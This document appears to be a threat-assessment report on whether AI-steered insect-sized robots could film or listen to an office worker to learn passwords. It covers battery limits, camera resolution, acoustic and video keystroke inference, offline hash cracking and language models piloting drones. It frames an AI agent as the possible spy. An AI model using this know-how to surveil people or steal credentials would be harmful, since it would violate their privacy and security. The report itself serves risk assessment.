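As calculated in the previous section, the robot could carry about 550 milligrams more and still fly accurately. Suppose all of that went to a battery, with nothing left for a camera. The cell in the Chinese robot weighs 350 milligrams and holds 10 milliamp-hours at 3.7 volts, so it stores 133 joules and has an energy density of about 106 watt-hours per kilogram. That density seems typical for small cells. *Braking and Body Angles Control of an Insect-Computer Hybrid Robot* (2021) lists a cell with the same weight and capacity, and a six-gram cell in *Analysis and Testing of a Flyable Micro Flapping-Wing Rotor* works out at about 92 watt-hours per kilogram.

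At 106 watt-hours per kilogram, the MIT robot's 550 milligrams of battery would hold about 209 joules. The table shows how long that would last, with each row adding a complication to the one above.

| Assumption | Power from the battery | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| The wings use 2.04 W and the electronics 0.12 W, as now | 2.2 W | 97 s |
| The wings work harder to lift the battery | 3.6 W | 58 s |
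| A converter wastes 55% of the energy for the wings | 7.8 W | 27 s |
| The converter takes 173 mg of the 550 mg | 7.8 W | 18 s |

Even 18 seconds is optimistic, because there is a limit to how fast a battery can deliver its energy. In controlled flight, the Chinese robot drew about 1.8 watts per gram of battery, and the six-gram cell can deliver about 2.3 watts per gram. At those rates, 550 milligrams of battery would supply between 1.0 and 1.3 watts. The MIT robot would need 3.6 watts even with a perfect converter, so it wouldn't take off.

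Hsiao and colleagues estimate 1 to 1.5 grams for batteries and power electronics in a robot 15 to 35% larger than the present one. By the formula above, a robot at the heavy end of that range would need about five watts to hover, but 1.5 grams of the six-gram cell's material would supply only 3.4 watts. The plan probably depends on batteries that discharge faster or muscles that waste less energy.

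The Chinese robot's muscles waste far less power, so it lifts about 9 grams for each watt they receive, compared with 0.6 grams for the MIT robot. Its muscles are made of a ceramic that bends under voltage. Channel 24 reports that such ceramics break easily in collisions, which is why researchers at Harvard switched to soft muscles like those in the MIT robot. The Chinese robot therefore has better endurance, while the MIT robot has better steering and is tougher. Kevin Chen, who leads the MIT laboratory, expects a fully autonomous insect-sized robot to fly outside a laboratory within two years. That seems plausible, but these figures suggest it would fly for minutes rather than hours.

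### Landing and waiting

The University of Washington's beetle camera ran for up to six hours on a 10 milliamp-hour battery, according to *Wireless steerable vision for live insects and insect-scale robots*. If the battery was an ordinary 3.7-volt lithium cell, it held 133 joules, the same as the battery in the Chinese robot, and the camera drew an average of about 6 milliwatts over the six hours. The MIT robot would use the same energy in about a minute of flight.

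The six hours depended on the motion trigger. One of the engineers told McQuate (2020, *A GoPro for beetles*) that the same battery lasted one to two hours with continuous streaming.

To estimate how long a flying robot could watch an office, suppose someone gave the Chinese robot the beetle camera and steering that weighed nothing. The robot would weigh 1,232 milligrams, just under the 1,250 that its wings lift at 400 milliwatts. In the four-minute flight, its battery delivered about 96 joules. Flying one minute to the desk and one minute back would use half of that. The remaining 48 joules would run the camera for about two hours with a motion trigger, or for 20 to 45 minutes of continuous video. A robot that didn't need to come back could watch for about an hour longer with the trigger.

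These times are also optimistic, since 18 milligrams of spare lift is too little for good control, and flying at higher power would reduce how long the robot could wait. An operator would need to know roughly when the employee logs in. Two hours might be enough if the employee types a password at nine every morning, but not if they log in at unpredictable times.

Walking is slower than flying but could take a robot further. The University of Washington team also built a walking robot, 1.6 by 2 centimetres, that carries the camera and moves by vibrating. The vibration blurred its pictures, so the team made it stop for each one. With these stops, it moved at 2 to 3 centimetres a second and ran for about 90 minutes, according to McQuate. At 2.5 centimetres a second, it would cover about 135 metres. The MIT robot's fastest reported speed on its own sensors was 68 centimetres a second, so it would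 cover about 40 metres in the 58 seconds listed in the table for a perfect converter. But a walking robot this small might not be able to cross a carpet or climb a desk leg.

A living insect avoids most of this problem because it powers its own movement. The beetles in *Braking and Body Angles Control of an Insect-Computer Hybrid Robot* flew with a wireless backpack that weighed 1.2 grams including the battery, and the weight barely affected their speed. The beetle camera and its battery together weigh less than that. On energy alone, a cyborg beetle is a better flying spy than any robot of its size, although it is harder to steer and may wander off when it should be watching.

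### Power from light, lasers and magnets

Another way to save weight is to leave out the battery and send power to the robot. Lu and colleagues report that RoboFly's laser-powered lift-off in 2018 lasted less than a tenth of a second. Channel 24 notes that the beam would be dangerous to people's eyes.

The solar-powered RoboBee of 2019 needed light about three times brighter than normal sunlight. Its flights lasted only a couple of seconds, according to The Boston Globe's *Harvard researchers unveil new robot ‘bee’ that can fly* (2019). Its makers believed better solar cells and circuits could keep it in the air for several minutes.

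In 2024, engineers at China's Beihang University presented CoulombFly, a solar-powered flying robot. *Sunlight-powered sustained flight of an ultralight micro aerial vehicle* reports that it weighs 4.21 grams, uses 0.568 watts and flew in ordinary sunlight of 920 watts per square metre. According to Nature Asia, it stayed up for an hour in an endurance test, while most flying machines under ten grams last less than ten minutes.

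CoulombFly uses about a quarter of the power of the MIT robot, although it weighs three times as much. This is partly because its motor works by static electricity and stays efficient at small sizes, and partly because its 10-centimetre propeller gives it a large A in the formula. The propeller also makes it much bigger than an insect. Tom's Hardware gives its wingspan as 20 centimetres.

None of these solar flyers would work under office lights. A well-lit desk receives about 500 lux, or roughly 1.7 watts per square metre from white LEDs. CoulombFly flew in light more than 500 times as strong, and the RoboBee needed well over 1,500 times as much.

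Light could still recharge a robot that has landed, and Lu and colleagues plan to add solar charging to theirs. One square centimetre of solar cells that turn 20% of the light into electricity would take about 45 days to refill a 133-joule battery on a desk, but about two hours in direct sun on a windowsill. So a robot that could see the keyboard from a sunny window might keep working for weeks, if nobody found it and its parts lasted.

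Radio waves and magnetic fields can power a robot without sunlight, but so far only for very short times or over very short distances. A radio-powered robot flew for less than a second in 2021. In 2025 engineers at Berkeley showed a 21-milligram robot, less than a centimetre across, that spins in a changing magnetic field. A 162-milligram version, about twice as wide, lifted a 110-milligram infrared sensor, so the payload is promising. But the smaller robot can fly only about 10 centimetres from its power source, according to ZME Science's *The World’s Smallest Flying Robot Is Here*, and the team hopes to extend this to about a metre. Even at that range, a spy would need to put magnetic coils close to the target, and could hide an ordinary camera there instead.

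### Wind and draughts

Moving air is a bigger problem for a small robot than for a large one. Halving a robot's length cuts the area that catches the wind to a quarter and its weight to an eighth, so the wind pushes it about twice as hard relative to its weight.

The Chinese robot can't steer against even a gentle draught. Air in a comfortable office usually moves at less than about 0.2 metres a second where people sit, though it can move much faster near a vent. If the robot drifted with the air at 0.2 metres a second, it could travel about 25 metres during its two minutes of controlled flight, though it would probably hit a wall first.

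The MIT robot would do better. At 68 centimetres a second, it would cross a ten-metre room in about 15 seconds in still air and 21 seconds against the draught. Its optical-flow sensor would also detect sideways drift.

Flying in through an open window is much harder. The CIA's dragonfly could not cope with crosswinds above 2.2 metres a second, and a headwind that strong would carry the MIT robot backwards at about 1.5 metres a second. The MIT robot may be able to fly faster than it did in these tests. SciTechDaily's *MIT’s Tiny Flying Robot Just Learned To Move Like a Real Insect* describes an earlier version that performed ten somersaults in 11 seconds while wind pushed against it, but that version relied on outside tracking, which a spy robot wouldn't have. For now, a robot carried into the building in somebody's pocket has a much better chance of reaching the desk than one that flies in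 from the street.

### Getting the recording out

Sending pictures takes far less energy than flying. Based on its streaming time, the beetle camera uses roughly 7 to 18 millijoules per picture, assuming that the faster frame rate goes with the shorter battery life. The camera could take and send more than 100 pictures with the energy the MIT robot uses in one second of flight.

Range is more of a problem. The beetle camera's makers claim a range of up to 120 metres, and walls would reduce it. In open space, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so if a wall let through a sixteenth of the signal, the range would fall to a quarter, or 30 metres. A second wall like it would reduce the range to 7.5 metres. These figures are rough because walls vary a great deal and signals also travel through doors and along corridors.

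Smaller circuits may have less range. Lu and colleagues flew their robot to a height of just over 10 metres and say that the range of its Bluetooth radio and the laboratory ceiling limited the test.

An AI agent on the other side of the world could still receive the video, because the robot only has to send it to a phone or another device with an internet connection. But that device has to be close by, perhaps in a courier's bag, in the next room or in a car outside.

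Some methods send data farther or with less energy, but each has a drawback. An abstract in the US National Science Foundation's repository, listed beside *Wireless steerable vision for live insects and insect-scale robots*, describes a 98-milligram sensor that drones or moths can drop in flight. Its radio sends 33 kilobits a second up to a kilometre. At that rate, one beetle-camera picture, which is about 154 kilobits at one byte per pixel, would take nearly five seconds to send. Ten seconds of video at five frames a second would take almost four minutes.

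The same sensor can run for 1.3 to 2.5 years on a 68-milligram battery if it sends only 10 to 50 short packets of data an hour. If each packet held 100 bytes, sending one uncompressed picture would take about four hours at 50 packets an hour. Such a sensor could report whenever somebody entered a room for more than a year, but it couldn't send video of them typing.

A camera can also save energy by reflecting radio waves from a nearby transmitter instead of producing its own, a technique known as backscatter. *Ultra-low-power Wireless Streaming Cameras* (2017) describes such a camera, which its makers tested on a five-centimetre wheeled robot. The camera streams video on at most 2.36 milliwatts, so a 133-joule battery could run it for more than 15 hours. The attacker would then need to place both a transmitter and a receiver near the robot.

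A robot could instead store the video and deliver it later. The MIT robot's processor has room for only 15.6 seconds of flight data, so it would need extra memory, but this needn't be heavy. A microSD card weighs roughly a quarter to half a gram and could easily hold eight hours of beetle-camera pictures, which at one a second would take up about 550 megabytes uncompressed. If the robot could pick out the moment of typing, it could keep just ten seconds of video, which would take up about one megabyte.

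A robot that stores its video doesn't need a receiver within range while it records, but somebody has to collect it afterward, or it has to save enough energy to move within range of a receiver. The AI also couldn't correct mistakes during the recording. If the employee's shoulder blocked the view of the keyboard, the AI wouldn't find out until it received the video.

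## What would a robot have to see or hear to learn a password?

A robot could learn a password by photographing a note or screen that shows it, filming the fingers that type it, or recording the sound of the keys. A written note would be by far the easiest target. The best published work on filming fingers used a much better camera than the one on the University of Washington's beetle, and still produced only a long list of possible passwords. Recording sound probably suits a tiny robot better than filming, because a microphone doesn't need a view of the keyboard and doesn't miss key presses between frames.

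### Reading a note or a screen

A password on a sticky note stays still, so one sharp picture is enough. The beetle camera's pictures are 160 pixels wide. If a letter must be at least five pixels tall to be legible, and the lens takes in a scene as wide as it is far away, the camera could read handwriting five millimetres tall from about 16 centimetres, and screen text three millimetres tall from about 10 centimetres. Its slow frame rate wouldn't matter, but somebody would have to steer the camera to the note.

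A sensor with more pixels could read from further away, but only up to a point, because light spreads out when it passes through a small opening. The smallest angle that a lens can resolve, in radians, is roughly

θ ≈ 1.22 λ / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the width of the lens. For green light and a lens one millimetre wide, this works out at details 0.67 millimetres apart, seen from a metre away. If a letter needs five such details from top to bottom, the lens can't read three-millimetre letters from more than about 90 centimetres, however many pixels sit behind it. An AI can often guess a blurred word from the words around it, but a random password gives it nothing to guess from.

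Most login screens show a row of dots instead of the password. The timing of the dots gives clues to the password, because some pairs of keys take longer to type than others. Balagani, Cardaioli and colleagues (2019), in *PILOT*, filmed the dots appearing at 120 frames a second and used the gaps between them to decide which passwords to guess first. This made guessing 25% to 385% faster on average, depending on the password. The beetle camera takes at most five pictures a second, so it could time each dot only to the nearest fifth of a second, about as long as the gaps themselves.

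A screen also shows emails, documents and messages, which may be worth more than the password, and a robot that can read them doesn't need to log in.

### Password hashes and offline guessing

The strongest results on filming fingers assume that the attacker has already stolen the password's hash, a scrambled form that is easy to calculate from the password but practically impossible to turn back. A well-run service stores this hash instead of the password itself. When somebody logs in, the service scrambles what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

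A thief who steals the hashes can do the same on another computer, scrambling and comparing one guess after another. This is called offline guessing, and it avoids limits such as a login page locking an account after ten wrong attempts. Many services mix random data, called a salt, into each hash so that two people with the same password have different hashes. The salt doesn't stop offline guessing, because the service stores it next to the hash and the thief gets both.

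The time it takes depends on how far down the attacker's list the right password is:

time = position in the list / guesses per second

*Watch and Crack* (Orenbach and Wool, 2026) assumes 10 billion guesses a second, which is realistic for a modern graphics card and a fast hash. At that rate, an attacker can try 36 trillion passwords in an hour. Some services use slow hashes, such as bcrypt or Argon2, which make each guess take more time or memory. If a slow hash allowed only 10,000 guesses a second (an invented figure), trying the same 36 trillion passwords would take 114 years.

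A video that narrows a password to a few trillion possibilities is therefore very useful to an attacker who has a fast hash of the password, but almost useless to one who has only the login page and ten attempts.

### What a pair of smart glasses could film

Orenbach and Wool, of Tel Aviv University, published their experiment in September 2026. Sixteen people aged 18 to 65 typed passwords on a phone while a researcher wearing Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses sat 0.8 to 1 metre in front of them. The glasses look ordinary but have a camera in the frame. Nine of the 18 test passwords had been chosen by people and came from a collection of leaked passwords. A password manager generated the other nine at random. Each set had one password of every length from 8 to 16 characters.

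Each person also typed one more password three times, with and without corrections, which brought the total to 336 videos. Two people then made another 232, varying the distance, height, angle and type of phone, for 568 videos altogether.

The software estimates where the fingertip landed at each press, without reading the password off the screen. Because the keys on a phone are only millimetres apart, several keys are usually possible. The same spot can also mean a small letter, a capital, a digit or a symbol, depending on which keyboard layout is showing. The software can therefore only give a probability for each key.

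A second set of probabilities comes from people's habits. Orenbach and Wool used 2.19 billion leaked passwords to work out which keys people tend to press at each point in a password. They then multiplied the two:

P(key) ∝ P(key, from the video) × P(key, from habits)

As an invented example, suppose the estimates from the video are a 50% chance that the key pressed was "o", 40% for "p" and 10% for "i", and that people press these keys at that point 6%, 1% and 3% of the time. Multiplying each pair gives 0.030, 0.004 and 0.003, and dividing 0.030 by the total raises the chance of "o" to about 81%. The attacker tries the most likely combinations first.

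Narrowing down each key press even a little greatly reduces the number of possible passwords. One of the random ten-character passwords took 16 presses because the typist had to keep switching layouts. If each press could be any of the 115 keys on Google's phone keyboard, there would be about 10³³ possible sequences. If the video narrowed each press to eight keys, there would be 281 trillion, and a computer making 10 billion guesses a second could try them all in about eight hours.

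The software identified the right number of key presses in 77.8% of attempts. This is not the share of passwords cracked. If the software misses one press or adds one that never happened, every candidate on the list has the wrong length, so Orenbach and Wool count the attempt as a failure. Their cracking times apply only to the attempts that passed this test:

| Password | Time from habits alone | Time with the video as well |
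|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen, 10 to 16 characters | Centuries | Hours to days at most |
| Random, up to 13 characters | Centuries or far longer for most lengths | Under an hour |
| Random, 14 to 16 characters | Far longer than centuries | Centuries |

For human-chosen passwords, adding the video to the habits made the attacker's list between a million and a billion billion times shorter. With random passwords, nearly all of the reduction came from the video.

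The software did worst with fast typists. It identified the right number of presses in only about 30% of attempts by the two youngest people, aged 18 and 21, who typed fastest and moved their fingers one or two centimetres between keys. Longer passwords also gave it more chances to make a mistake. It found every press for 94% of the participants when they typed the eight-character human-chosen password, but for only half of them when they typed the 16-character random one.

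The attack worked from up to 1.8 metres away. It worked best from the front, with the camera 30 to 50 centimetres above the phone, and less well from the side. These findings are less certain than the main results because the tests used only two typists and one password.

### Would it work outside the experiment?

The results depend on several assumptions, and some of them suit a robot better than others:

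- The attacker has the password's hash, and the service used a fast one. In the office case, somebody would have to break into the company's systems, or into another service where the employee uses the same password, before the robot's video was much use.
- The camera hardly moves. The researcher tried to hold still, and beyond 1.8 metres even small head movements spoiled the video. A robot perched on a shelf would probably be steadier than a person's head, but a hovering one would be much worse. The MIT robot strays by two to four centimetres while it hovers, several times the width of a phone key.
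- The typist sits fairly still, with the screen and fingers in view. Tilting the phone towards the body would defeat the attack.
- The typists had practised passwords that the researchers gave them. People may type a password that they have used for years faster and with smaller movements, which would make it harder to follow.
- The attacker knows when somebody is typing a password. This may be easier in an office, where many people log in when they arrive.

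The biggest difference is that these people typed on phones, whereas the employee in the office case uses a computer keyboard. Its keys are about three times as far apart, which helps the camera. But the typist may use all ten fingers, and the hands hide many of the keys.

The evidence on computer keyboards is weaker. Orenbach and Wool describe a 2021 study by Sabra and colleagues, who tried to work out what people typed from their upper-body movements in video calls. They found 18.9% of the passwords within 50 guesses, and they needed a list of common passwords to do it. This rate is low, but 50 guesses is closer to what a login page might allow over a few weeks.

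### Could the beetle camera do the same?

The amount of detail a camera captures depends on how many columns of pixels it spreads across the scene:

pixels per millimetre = number of columns / width of the scene in millimetres

If two cameras have the same field of view, the width of the scene each one captures is proportional to its distance. A camera with a twelfth as many pixel columns therefore has to be at a twelfth of the distance to capture the same detail.

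The smart glasses film at up to 1080p, which normally means a frame 1,920 pixels wide. The beetle camera's frame is 160 pixels wide, a twelfth of that, so with the same field of view it would have to film the phone from about 15 centimetres away instead of 1.8 metres to capture the same detail. If the glasses filmed upright video, 1,080 pixels wide, the distance would be about 27 centimetres. At either distance, the robot would be between the phone and the typist's face, probably with nothing to perch on.

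Typing on a computer keyboard is easier to make out because the keys are further apart. By the same arithmetic, the beetle camera could film it from roughly 45 to 80 centimetres away, so its resolution might be high enough for a robot sitting on top of the monitor. A lens with a narrower view would work from further away, but someone would have to aim it more carefully.

The frame rate is a more serious problem. *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text* (Okada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) reports that typical users press a key every 200 to 400 milliseconds. If someone presses four keys a second, a camera recording one frame a second misses at least three of every four presses. At five frames a second, it records slightly more than one frame per press, but that frame may show the finger on its way to the key.

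If each press lasts a tenth of a second, a camera recording five frames a second catches a given press about half the time. "Myspace0", one of the test passwords, takes ten presses on a phone because the capital and the digit each need an extra one. If the frames fall at random, the chance of catching all ten is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand.

An employee who types the same password every morning gives the robot more chances. After seven logins, there is about a 92% chance that it would have caught all ten keypresses at least once. Somebody would then have to match up seven incomplete recordings. The beetle camera's battery also lasts six hours at most, so recording on seven mornings would take seven charges or seven robots.

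A camera of the same mass that took 640-by-480-pixel pictures at 30 frames a second could solve both problems. It could film from four times as far away and would get about three frames of every press. But it would also produce 96 times as many pixels a second as the beetle camera at its fastest. If capturing and sending each pixel took as much energy as it does in the beetle camera, the new camera would draw between three and nine watts and drain the same battery in less than a minute.

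Newer electronics would probably use less energy per pixel, and the robot could compress the video or keep only the part that shows the hands. A camera good enough to follow fingers may well fit on a future robot, but the robot's battery and radio would also have to improve.

### Listening to the keys

Each key on a keyboard sounds slightly different, partly because the case vibrates differently depending on where the key is. A microphone can pick up these differences in the dark or from behind the employee. Modern phone microphones weigh a few hundredths of a gram, while the microphone for the CIA's dragonfly was still too heavy when that project ended.

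Sound also takes up less data than good video. Okada and colleagues recorded 44,100 measurements a second. At two bytes each, that is 88 kilobytes a second, slightly less than the beetle camera's uncompressed video at five frames a second. A robot that could send the beetle camera's pictures could therefore send sound instead, which would include every key press. The robot would have to land first, though, because its wings would be much louder than the keys.

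For more than 20 years, researchers have studied keystroke inference, which means working out what somebody typed from a side channel. *Don't Skype & Type! Acoustic Eavesdropping in Voice-Over-IP* (2016) showed that the sound of typing in an internet call could make guessing random passwords much faster. Orenbach and Wool mention later work that identified up to 95% of the keys pressed on a laptop from phone recordings.

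Language models have since made the method more powerful, because they can correct mistakes. If the sounds seem to spell "meetinh", the last letter was almost certainly a "g". *Making Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Noisy Keyboards Viable* (2025) uses a language model in this way. *Practical Acoustic Eavesdropping On Typed Passphrases* (2025) uses dictionaries to work out passphrases, which are long passwords made of ordinary words.

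Okada and colleagues went further in 2026 by letting the language model help decide which sound belongs to which key. Their software groups similar sounds, then looks for the assignment of letters that makes the whole text read as English, like solving a simple cipher. They did not need earlier recordings of the keyboard labeled with the correct keys. A person helped by identifying one press of the space bar by ear and could correct the software when it misjudged where a key press began.

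The researchers tested the method on four laptops and three business-style emails, with a phone next to the laptop. Their score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect copy. After 150 key presses, the average score was 0.94, or about six wrong characters in every hundred. At the typing speed in their tests, 150 presses take less than a minute. Two older methods scored 0.40 and 0.31 on the same recordings, even with the same help from a language model at the end.

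This is a serious threat to emails and documents, but less so to passwords. After only 100 key presses, the average score was 0.44. A password usually takes far fewer presses and doesn't read as English. An attacker might learn how each key on the laptop sounds from an hour of emails, then use that to work out the password. Okada and colleagues didn't test this, and they list random passwords, digits and symbols as future work.

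### Unfamiliar keyboards

An attacker who can't collect enough typing from the target has to use software trained on other keyboards, which is much less accurate. For *DECKER*, Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) recorded 53 people on 37 laptop keyboards and trained several standard AI models to recognise single key presses. The models identified 88% to 95% of presses on keyboards from their training data, but only 48% to 58% on new ones.

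*Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (Maurya, 2026) explains that these models had mostly learned to recognise the keyboard rather than the keys. Each laptop's switches and case affect every sound it makes, and a model trained on that laptop comes to rely on those effects. The paper's system, DECKER, filters out much of them. It identified 98.9% of key presses on familiar keyboards and 81.3% on new ones.

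A password needs every character to be right. If mistakes are independent, the chance that the software's first guess at a ten-character password is correct is its accuracy per key to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per key | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 98.9% (DECKER, familiar keyboard) | 90% |
| 81.3% (DECKER, new keyboard) | 13% |
| 58.1% (best single standard model, new keyboard) | 0.4% |

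A 13% chance of guessing the password on the first attempt would be dangerous because the attacker wouldn't need a stolen hash. The attacker could also try the next few candidates before the account locked. Maurya found that when DECKER is wrong, it usually picks a neighbouring key, so the right password may be among the early guesses.

The independence assumption may be wrong, however. Maurya and colleagues report that DECKER, without a language model, got 42.6% of sentences entirely right. If it made mistakes at random on 18.7% of key presses, it would get a 50-character sentence right only about once in 30,000 attempts. For both figures to hold, the mistakes must be heavily concentrated in some of the recordings. The software may transcribe some people or keyboards almost perfectly and others badly, and an attacker wouldn't know in advance how well it would work on the employee.

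Language models help less with passwords than with sentences. GPT-4 raised the share of sentences that were exactly right from 42.6% to 72.8%. A language model added 8 to 12 percentage points to the share of exact matches for passwords of the kind people choose, and at most three points for random passwords. As in the smart-glasses experiment, knowing human habits helps an attacker very little when the password is random.

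### Distance and noise

Okada and colleagues also recorded typing from three metres away on the same desk and through a wall, and the score reached about 0.9 after 150 to 250 key presses. But both tests used a contact microphone, which picks up vibrations in the desk or wall instead of sound in the air. A robot standing on the desk might be able to pick up similar vibrations through its feet. A robot on the ceiling would have to listen through the air, and these results are little help in predicting how well that would work from three metres.

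Their noise tests used one laptop and one text. These are the scores after 200 key presses, with a loudspeaker playing a babble of voices:

| Loudness of the voices | Contact microphone on the desk, 3 m away | Contact microphone on the other side of the wall | Online meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 decibels | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| 50 decibels | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 60 decibels | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

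Sixty decibels is about as loud as a normal conversation nearby, so the method works well in a quiet office but may fail when people are talking. A steady hiss at the same loudness did much less harm, except through the wall. More typing helped in the online meeting, where the score at 60 decibels rose to 0.97 after 300 key presses, but on the desk the score never recovered.

A small robot would have the advantage of getting closer to the keyboard. In open air, moving from three metres to 30 centimetres away makes the keys 20 decibels louder, while voices from across the room stay about the same. That could be enough to work out what is being typed in a room where a more distant microphone would fail. Any other device with a microphone near the keyboard, including the employee's own laptop, would have the same advantage.

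### The analysis can happen elsewhere

A spy robot doesn't have to analyse what it records. Orenbach and Wool analysed a one-minute video in 10 to 12 minutes on a PC with a gaming graphics card. DECKER is much faster, processing about 430 key presses a second on an ordinary laptop. But the laptop uses six to eight watts while doing this, which would empty the beetle camera's battery in about 20 seconds. It makes far more sense for the robot to send or store the recording and for a computer elsewhere to analyse it.

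This is also where AI has improved the attack most. Orenbach and Wool used SAM 3, a general-purpose model that finds things in a picture from a written description such as "fingers". When they removed it, the share of usable attempts for one typist fell from 100% to 5.5%. SAM 3 and the other tools they used are publicly available. They did not release the software that combines these tools, but an AI agent that programs well could probably build its own version more easily than most human thieves could.

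The attacker can also keep a recording and analyse it again when better models come out. Those models might be able to interpret a blurred fingertip or a faint key press, and the result would still be useful if the employee hadn't changed the password.

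## Could an AI build, deliver and steer such robots without people?

No AI can do all of this yet. AI is closest to being able to steer the robots, since general AI models already fly ordinary drones around offices, though slowly and with many mistakes. Making an insect-scale robot still takes skilled people in a laboratory, and delivering it to the right spot takes someone with access to the room.

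### A fast loop and a slow planner

The MIT robot's control system has two layers. A fast loop measures the robot's tilt, height and speed and adjusts the wings to keep it steady. It runs 480 times a second, and Hsiao and colleagues consider 200 the minimum. A slower planner sets the target position the robot should fly to next. On the flight to the sunflower, a person set the target positions with a joystick.

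The team estimates from those landings that the planner has to update the target only once or twice a second. An AI model on a distant computer could in principle send these updates by radio. The team also thinks simple planning software could run on the spare core of the robot's own processor.

A general AI model could not replace the fast loop. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) connected language models to several simulated and real robots. Moving a robot dog's joints directly would have required about 83 commands a second, but the models can give only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The MIT robot's loop has to run at least 500 times faster than the models can give commands. The models did much better when they chose where the robot dog should go and a trained walking controller moved its legs.

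A small, specialised neural network can run the fast loop. The MIT laboratory described one in *Science Advances* in 2025. It imitates model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly predicts how the robot would move under different commands and picks the best command. The paper's version allows for gusts and errors by keeping the robot inside an imaginary tube around its planned path. These predictions are too slow to repeat hundreds of times a second, so the engineers trained the network to reproduce the results. The network reacts fast enough for somersaults, but something else still has to choose the path.

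The person with the joystick could also see the robot, the obstacles and the flower. An AI planner would need a camera on the robot to get that information. The University of Washington's beetle camera, at its fastest, would send pictures often enough for one or two decisions a second.

The planner would also need the robot's position. The robot's estimate of it drifts by about half a centimetre a second, so the planner would have to correct it every ten seconds to keep the error under five centimetres. It could do this by recognising something in the picture and working out the robot's position from it. Ten seconds is plenty of time for an AI model, but the correction has to be accurate to a few centimetres.

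The robot's estimate of its orientation also drifts, by about 1.2 degrees a second. The robot can use gravity to tell which way is down, but not which way it is facing. If most of this drift is in the heading, the robot could be 72 degrees off after a minute and fly towards the wrong desk. The drift in position gets worse with height, because the downward sensor picks up less detail from the floor. The sideways error was 13% larger when the robot hovered at 10 centimetres than at 5, and a desk is about 75 centimetres high.

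Finally, the planner needs a map, or at least earlier pictures of the room to compare with the camera's view, and somebody would have to collect those first.

### AI models as pilots

The published test most like the office case is Drone-Bench, which Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* describes. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs tests how AI models cope with real-world jobs. In Drone-Bench, a model has to make a small indoor drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. The task has five parts:

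- turning videos of the office into a map
- locating the drone on that map
- flying between rooms
- spotting the person from a photo of their face
- following the person

The models write software for each part rather than making every decision in flight. Andon Labs compares this software with what its own staff wrote using AI coding tools. Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models. In the best of ten simulated runs, it matched or beat the staff's software on four of the five parts, and on average it did so on three. It failed at making the map, where the best score was about 47% of the staff's.

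On a real drone, Fable 5's software followed a person more closely than the staff's did. But it couldn't get from one room to another, and it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The tests covered only slow flight in a single office. Anthropic was reporting on its own model, though Andon Labs ran the benchmark and didn't give Anthropic access to it.

In a different kind of test, the model makes each decision itself. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way, each on 160 simulated flights. Each model was given the view from the drone's front camera and could pick a point in the picture to fly towards, turn the drone, stop to think, or declare that it had arrived. The last two columns of the table show how far two small robots from earlier sections would travel at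 full speed while waiting for one decision.

| Model | Success rate | Time per decision | MIT robot, at 68 cm/s | Washington walking robot, at 2.5 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 64% | 3.5 s | 238 cm | 9 cm |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 58% | 2.0 s | 136 cm | 5 cm |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 1.4 s | 95 cm | 4 cm |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 2.9 s | 197 cm | 7 cm |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, after extra training | 31% | 0.6 s | 41 cm | 2 cm |

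The slower models often lost moving targets. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 87.5% of the targets that stood still in plain view but only 55% of those that moved. The MIT robot could fly more slowly or hover while it waited for a decision, but hovering also drains the battery. A robot with two minutes of flight would get 34 to 86 decisions from the four larger models. Slow decisions matter much less for a robot that walks, and hardly at all for one that has already landed on a shelf.

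Only the smallest model in the table is fast enough for the MIT team's estimate of one or two decisions a second. It never succeeded before Park and colleagues trained it on drone data, but afterwards it beat the larger models on a real drone.

Accuracy is a bigger problem than speed. In some of these flights, a drone only had to stop within five metres of its target to succeed, but the beetle camera would have to get within about 16 centimetres of a handwritten note to read it.

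The drones succeeded much more often when one AI gave orders to others that flew them. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 50% of its missions when it controlled four drones at once, and in 93% when it gave written orders to four copies of the faster Gemini Robotics-ER 2, each flying one drone. In the easiest missions, the drones had to read the number plates of parked cars, which they could do only from close up. Nearly every model succeeded in at least 70% of these when it gave orders. An AI looking for notes in an office could divide the work in the same way, although each model attempted only ten of the number-plate missions, all of them simulated.

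### Flights with real drones

A spy robot would need an AI model on a server to steer it, and this arrangement already exists for ordinary quadcopters. In *FlyMirage* (2026), a drone sends its camera view and estimated position to a server, where an AI model picks the next point to fly to. Collision-avoidance software then plans a path to that point. The drone completed five of ten indoor trials.

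*OpenFlyV2* (2026) describes a model that runs on a drone's onboard computer, so it doesn't need a radio link to a server. Without human help, the model followed written directions to landmarks in 48 of 100 flights. But the drone weighs several kilograms, and its computer is far too heavy for an insect-scale robot.

The best results come from *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026). Language models sent commands to the autopilots of small quadcopters and passed 25 of 27 trials in one day. One of the drones, which weighed less than 250 grams, held its position indoors with a laser distance sensor and an optical-flow sensor, the same two kinds of sensor that the MIT robot uses. The drones flew inside cages, and a human safety pilot was ready to take over throughout.

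### Robots on the ground

AI models get lost even when steering robots on the ground. Berman and colleagues asked several models to walk a real robot dog once around an office corridor, and every model failed. In some runs the dog missed the opening to the next corridor, and in others it ended up heading back the way it had come. In another test, Grok 4.1 Fast steered the dog towards a table's reflection in a glass door, and the researchers had to stop it. In simulation, telling the models which way the robot was facing helped more than most of the extra visual aids. The MIT robot loses this kind of information as it drifts.

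*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could control a wheeled robot that was supposed to find and deliver butter in an office. The robot's own software handled mapping and avoided obstacles. Each model tried each of six tasks five times. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%, while three people using the same controls averaged 95%.

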